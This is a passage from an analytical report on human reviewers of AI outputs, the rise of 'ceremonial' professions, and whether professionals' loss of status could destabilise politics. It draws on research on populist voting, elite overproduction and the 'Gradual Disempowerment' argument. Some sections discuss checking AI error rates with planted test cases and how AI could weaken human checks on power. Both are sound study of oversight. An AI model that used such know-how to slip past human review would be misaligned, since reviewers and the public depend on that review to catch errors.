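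Seeded test cases directly measure how many errors a reviewer catches. The employer slips cases with known errors into the queue, much as airport security systems insert fake images of weapons. If a reviewer caught 15 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate would probably be between about 19% and 44%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. But an employer can plant only the kinds of error someone has already thought of, so a good score doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a new kind. The employer must also make sure no planted error reaches a patient or customer.

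Checking a sample lets reviewers spend longer on each case. The next table uses the earlier example of software that makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. Reviewers have 167 hours, so they can spend one minute on every case or 20 minutes on each of 500. In this invented example, careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see and wrongly override 0.2% of correct outputs. The 500 riskiest cases contain half of all the errors.

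| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One minute on every case | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 20 minutes on 500 random cases | 9 | 1 | 192 |
| 20 minutes on the 500 riskiest cases | 90 | 1 | 111 |

The last row depends on someone knowing where the software is weak. Some OpenAI researchers, for example, may know which tasks their agents tend to fail. Random checks correct few errors, but they give a fair estimate of the overall error rate and may reveal weaknesses nobody suspected, so an employer would probably want both kinds of check.

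The evidence for protected time is mostly indirect. The Polish interviews show how little time clerks can end up with, but not how much another ten minutes would have helped. An easier step would be to make disagreeing no more work than agreeing, for example by asking clerks to justify a random share of the outputs they accept.

Regular practice without AI would make sense if the Norwegian doctors kept or recovered their skill by working alone. But nobody knows how much practice is enough. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also found polyps in 7.6 percentage points more of their colonoscopies when they had AI, so some of their patients would have been worse off on days when the doctors practiced without it.

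Removing the nominal role is reasonable when reviewers cause more harm than they prevent and nobody can find an affordable way to improve them. It also stops the organisation from using them as a moral crumple zone. But the organisation has to accept responsibility itself, monitor the software and give people a way to complain. If Poland had only taken away the clerks' right to change an unemployed person's group, the unemployed would have lost one of the few ways to correct a mistake.

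### Whether demoralised experts review worse

There is little evidence on whether experts who find their role pointless catch fewer errors. Hackman and Oldham found only a weak correlation between autonomy and managers' ratings of how effective people were. Nikolova and colleagues found that people put less effort into a task when they believed a machine had done the creative part, but they weren't looking for the machine's mistakes. The students who could only confirm or reject ChatGPT's work were the least satisfied, and their stories got worse. However, the rules that frustrated them also kept them from fixing the text, so their dissatisfaction may not have affected the stories.

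Unhappy reviewers may still be careful. One Danish engineer read the AI's code line by line because he was accountable for it, and that same accountability made many of his colleagues anxious. Other experts might override correct outputs to prove that they are still needed, which would introduce new errors even if they also caught more of the AI's.

An employer could test whether reviewers' morale affects how well they catch errors by planting errors and regularly asking reviewers how they feel about their work. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors in months when their morale was low, that would be some evidence that morale matters. The employer would also have to account for workload, because too many cases could make reviewers both miserable and careless.

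## Status loss among professionals and political stability

Experts who find their work pointless might review carelessly and also turn against the political system. Graduates mostly vote for mainstream parties, and professionals staff the courts, hospitals and ministries that governments work through. Some writers therefore fear that ceremonial professions could endanger political order.

Status loss among professionals would threaten political stability only if several things went wrong. Professionals who lost authority would have to feel that their standing had fallen, and vote differently as a result. Young people who had trained for a profession would have to be unable to enter it, and then organise against the system instead of retraining. Governments and companies would also have to become more dangerous once they no longer needed professionals to cooperate.

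| Link in the argument | Whom the main evidence covers | Standing for experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel low in status vote more for the radical right | Whole electorates | Extrapolated |
| People who keep jobs in a declining occupation turn to the populist right | Routine workers in three countries | Extrapolated, and disputed even for routine workers |
| People who miss the position they expected reject mainstream parties | German adults, including graduates | Plausible for those shut out of a profession, untested for those in ceremonial posts |
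| Graduates who fear replacement turn to the populist right | Graduates in 27 countries | Supported as a small correlation |
| Too many would-be elites destabilise a state | Past societies and the modern United States | Extrapolated |
| Professionals who can refuse restrain those in power | Individual historical cases | Supported by examples, but nobody has measured AI's effect |

Most of the research measures votes or attitudes. Voting for a radical party is lawful and may not destabilise anything, so the last step from discontent to disorder is the least tested.

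### Falling status and radical-right votes

Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, define subjective social status as the respect people believe others give them, and measure it with surveys that ask people to place themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. In 15 democracies in 2009, people who placed themselves lower were more likely to have voted for right-wing populist parties, which portray politics as a struggle between a pure people and a corrupt elite and usually oppose immigration. The predicted chance of such a vote was about 6% for people of medium-high status and about 11% for people of medium-low status.

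That comparison holds occupation, education, income and employment constant. This makes it more relevant to ceremonial professions, whose members may lose esteem while keeping their jobs and salaries. But Gidron and Hall warn that such associations can't establish causation.

They also found that the status of men aged 30 to 65 without a college education fell relative to the national average in 10 of 12 countries between about 1990 and 2014. They blame the loss of decent low-skilled jobs and a culture that increasingly values skills and degrees. Those changes probably helped experts. A doctor who loses some status may still be well above the average, and would have to join a movement that often campaigns against experts.

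On the other hand, Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* describes the far right's core supporters as people who feel they have something to lose, not necessarily those who already see themselves at the bottom. Experts have a lot to lose, and the loss may not have to be real to affect their politics. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* (2025) argues that perception drives political behaviour, whatever the data show. British translators' belief that the public thinks them unimportant could therefore influence their politics even if it is wrong.

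*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) examines the closest match to a ceremonial profession. It studies routine workers, the semi-skilled factory and office staff whose predictable tasks are easiest to automate and who make up 25–30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Many kept their jobs until retirement, but their occupations shrank because more people left and fewer joined. These workers seemed secure, but they could see other groups catching up or pulling further ahead.

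Kurer followed individuals over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, comparing those who stayed in routine work with those who left it by different routes. A sense of relative decline, rather than unemployment or hardship, drove support for right-wing populist parties. People who lost their jobs were more likely to respond with economic demands. In an earlier version of the paper, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether they moved to something better or worse.

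If experts reacted the same way, keeping them in ceremonial posts might be politically riskier than helping them leave. But most experts earn more than routine workers. An LSE blog post on European survey data found that the voters most likely to choose right-wing populists faced a high risk of automation and had incomes that barely lasted the month or ran out before it ended. American radiologists are nowhere near that position, though some freelance translators are much closer to it. *Who Is Left Behind?* identifies falling behind others in income, rather than simply having less money, as the economic source of radical-right support. That also fits translators, whose rates have fallen, better than radiologists.

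Kurer's explanation is disputed too. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) used British data from 1991 to 2008 to test whether routine workers' basic values changed, and found no significant turn towards authoritarian values. Status anxiety explained little of the link between automation risk and those values, and was mainly associated with left-wing economic views. The claim that threatened status makes people authoritarian therefore looks weaker, though routine workers may still have voted for the populist right for other reasons. Both studies found that losing a job makes people want more redistribution.

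### Positions people grew up expecting

A person can also feel cheated without ever having held the lost position. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, compared Germans' jobs with the jobs their upbringing would have led them to expect. They trained a statistical model to predict people's occupational status from facts such as their father's education and occupation, where they grew up and their school grades. The measure of disappointment is

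status gap = predicted occupational status − actual occupational status

so a positive gap means that someone fell short. The researchers then examined how nearly 6,000 people had voted in the 2017 federal election. Among people with similar education, income and other characteristics, a gap one standard deviation larger (15.5 points on the status scale) went with

- about 1.1 percentage points more abstention;
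- about 1.8 points more voting for the radical left or right, from a base of roughly 14%;
- about 2.7 points less voting for mainstream parties.

These differences are modest, come from a single election, and are concentrated among men. Women who fell short were hardly more likely to vote for radical parties, perhaps because women's prospects in general were improving, or because a father's job is a poor guide to what his daughter expected.

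Disappointed people tended towards the radical right if their fathers had low- or middle-skilled jobs and towards the radical left if their fathers had high-status jobs, though the second estimate is uncertain. A lawyer's son who can't become a lawyer might therefore want a different economic system rather than a return to the past.

The measure can't detect when a profession has become ceremonial, because it scores each occupation by its members' typical education and income. A doctor who signs whatever the software decides gets the same score as one who makes every decision. The study is much more relevant to people who never enter a profession. Most of the early-career mathematicians surveyed in 2026 thought their chance of staying in the field had fallen, and Chinese translators described a market closed to beginners. Neither survey shows whether such people feel politically betrayed.

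Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that the disruption may be temporary, because people who grow up with poorer prospects may expect less. Expectations about expert careers have had little time to adjust. A doctor can spend a decade in training, so many who will qualify in the early 2030s chose medicine before they had reason to think software might take over doctors' decisions.

### More aspirants than posts

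Peter Turchin, a former population biologist who builds mathematical models of history, thinks disappointed elites are more dangerous than disappointed people in general. In his theory of "elite overproduction", a society produces more people who expect power and high status than it has positions for. Some of those who miss out become a "counter-elite" and organise popular discontent against those in charge. They have the education, contacts and confidence that most angry citizens lack.

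The theory builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions. In a 2013 paper, Turchin combined three pressures into one index:

political stress = popular discontent × elite competition × state financial distress

elite competition = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government posts)

Relative elite income is the average elite income divided by GDP per person. For example, suppose AI cuts the number of posts by 20% and relative elite income by 10%. Elite competition then rises by about 39%, since 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) is about 1.39. If nothing else changes, the whole index rises by the same percentage. Because the three pressures multiply, elite competition does little harm in a country with contented workers and a solvent state.

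Turchin has to use rough substitutes for some of these quantities, such as the number of lawyers in the United States, where many politicians trained in law. That number tripled from about 400,000 in the mid-1970s to 1.2 million in 2011, while the population grew by about 45%, so the number of lawyers per person roughly doubled. But this doesn't show there were too many lawyers, because demand for legal work may also have grown.

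The theory's best-known success is Turchin's 2010 forecast in *Nature* that instability in the United States and western Europe would rise towards a peak around 2020. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reviewed the forecast in 2020 and found that anti-government protests and riots had increased in many of those countries. This is only one forecast, however, and a pandemic and the spread of social media could also have contributed to the unrest.

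Many historians distrust the approach. Robert Darnton wrote in 1999 that most of them had stopped believing in general laws of history after a century of grand theories. Daniel Szechi has pointed out that the surviving records are too patchy for this kind of work, since they may give grain prices in a few medieval towns but not how most people lived. *Nature* retracted a 2019 paper on religion and social complexity that Turchin co-wrote, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that its conclusion depended on counting missing evidence as evidence of absence. The theory of elite overproduction, which that paper didn't address, also relies on uneven historical data.

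A ceremonial profession hardly affects Turchin's index, because its members still have posts and incomes. The danger would come from graduates who can't get those posts. A rule that protects every current doctor's role in signing off decisions may keep those doctors content while their employers hire no new ones, and universities could keep producing graduates for years. Many of those graduates would probably retrain, however, and later students would choose other fields. To become a counter-elite in Turchin's sense, the graduates would also need followers with grievances of their own.

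### The power to refuse

Governments and companies need professionals to carry out their plans. Professionals can therefore affect political order by objecting, telling a journalist or resigning, even if they don't vote differently or lead a revolt.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order, but the refusals turned the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon left office ten months later.

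*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run them. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its laws, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does this work more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use it, and the state has less reason to care what people want. Voting and other formal controls might then survive but lose their force, even if no AI system misbehaves.

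A ceremonial profession would be an early stage of this process. Its members would still have to give their consent, but they would lose much of the leverage they once had from refusing.

| What a professional can do | In an ordinary expert role | In a ceremonial role |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | Blocks a decision the expert understands | Still blocks it where the law requires a signature, but the expert may not know which decisions to refuse |
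| Tell outsiders | Can explain what is happening and why it is wrong | Can describe the procedure, but perhaps not what the software does |
| Resign | Takes away skills that are hard to replace | Takes away a signature that is easy to replace |

A harmful plan that needs fewer people also generally has fewer chances to fail. Suppose a plan needs 300 professionals, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 95%. If software does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance is below 10%. Real people influence each other, so the true figures would differ.

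People in ceremonial posts can still act as a check on their employers. The public learned of Cigna's batch refusals partly because former employees talked to reporters. An insurer with no doctors in the process would have had fewer potential witnesses.

Professionals have also often failed to refuse. The historian Michael Kater estimates that nearly 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi party. Their expertise and high standing didn't make them a reliable obstacle to the regime, and many helped carry out its crimes. Estimating how much resistance AI would remove requires knowing how often professionals have resisted, and nobody has a good figure for that.

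The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Kulveit and colleagues that gradual disempowerment seems unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People who still had votes, property and loyal AI advisers could presumably see the danger and act. This reply is strong if nearly everyone has such an adviser and still has some power to act on its advice. It is less reassuring if a few people control the systems that run a ministry, because software that does what they intend won't refuse a bad order.

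Another answer is to build refusal into the software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break certain laws, even when their users tell them to. Such agents might refuse more consistently than frightened officials do. But Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor would have been a hard case for them. Its legality was disputed, and Richardson refused partly because he had promised the Senate to protect the investigation.

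### Why professionals may stay moderate

People with a professional title and a salary usually lose more from disorder than they gain. Kurer's study of routine workers shows that a secure job doesn't always keep people content, but few of those workers had a radiologist's income or a doctor's social position.

Money may not fully compensate people for losing their work. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. A third of the workers he could classify valued their job mainly for its purpose, the chance to learn or its contribution to society, and 17% mainly for status. About a fifth of all workers said they wouldn't leave even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Those who valued status most would leave for the lowest guaranteed income, typically 60% of their salary, and more than half of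 them would have looked for other paid work or started a business. People who care about status may therefore be quicker to seek it elsewhere than to defend a job that no longer provides it.

Professionals can also complain effectively through ordinary politics, because they have associations, lawyers and access to legislators. California's law that only clinicians may refuse coverage on medical grounds shows that legislators will act to protect doctors' decisions, and thousands of mathematicians signed a declaration against the AI industry's conduct within days. Routine office workers had far fewer ways to be heard. However, lobbying may only preserve the requirement that a professional sign off on decisions, without preserving the professional's role in making them. That would satisfy a profession's leaders more readily than its members.

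### AI exposure and political attitudes

Most of the evidence on automation and voting concerns industrial robots or routine work. The best study of graduates, *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025), uses a survey of 27 countries from late 2022. About a third of graduates thought a robot, software or AI was likely to replace their job within five years, a similar share to that among people without a degree. Graduates who thought so were about 3 percentage points more likely to support the populist right than graduates who didn't (p = 0.021). Among people without a degree, the same belief made no significant difference.

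This is direct evidence that fear of replacement and radical voting can be correlated among educated people, but it doesn't show that the fear causes the voting. People who already distrust the system may also be more pessimistic about their jobs. The survey ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and its questions were about losing a job, not about keeping one that no longer involves much judgement.

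The effect would also be small across the whole electorate. If 40% of voters are graduates, a third of those graduates feel replaceable, and this raises support for the populist right by 3 percentage points within that third, the populist right's total vote rises by about 0.4 points. That is far from a crisis, though it could decide a close election.

Studies of AI in particular have reached conflicting results about how it affects workers' politics. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* used surveys from 26 European countries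 and found that workers in exposed occupations supported the radical right more, apparently because they trusted politicians less and wrongly blamed migration for their problems.

The two studies cover different sets of countries. The second also measures exposure by how far the capabilities described in patents overlap with an occupation's tasks, which doesn't show whether AI helps workers or takes over their decisions. Both studies would give the same exposure to a radiologist who finds more clots with AI and one who only approves its reports, because they have the same occupation.

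Jacobs asked people whether they expected AI to replace their own job. Those who did were not significantly more likely to intend to vote for right-wing or populist parties, and they had a somewhat more favourable view of AI's effect on politics. Many of them expected AI to be good for jobs in their industry. People who expected AI to harm their industry were much more negative about its political effects, especially if they valued their work for more than money. In Britain, they were also more likely to think the system is "rigged".

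This is the best hint so far that experts who love their work might react strongly if they saw their whole profession decline. But it can't establish causation. Jacobs also works part-time at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause. *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, from the University of Vienna, reports that people in the United States and Britain expressed less trust in democratic institutions after researchers told them that AI replaces jobs. The researchers argue that telling people AI's future isn't fixed can counteract this. The experiments show that beliefs about AI can affect trust before anyone loses a job, but they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether people act on it.

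Action may be much rarer than discontent. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who hadn't read a political statement about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed one. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but optimistic or balanced statements reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points. Bringing AI into politics also reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why parties had given the issue so little attention.

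### The 2026 midterms in the United States

By the November 2026 midterms, American parties were campaigning more on AI. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates of both parties raising job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Of these issues, only job losses have much to do with professionals' status.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, found that AI didn't seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups campaigning for AI safety did well, but that doesn't show that people chose candidates because of AI.

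Before the elections, Leicht pointed out in *AI & Jobs* that white-collar, urban and younger workers are more exposed to AI, so the Democrats' voters have more to fear from it. Leicht was unsure how much this would matter, because anxiety usually has more political effect than job losses. Well-paid workers didn't seem especially anxious. In a poll reported in Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. A high income isn't the same as a profession, but if professionals had been turning against the system over AI by 2026, better-paid workers should have been more worried than lower-paid ones in a poll like this.
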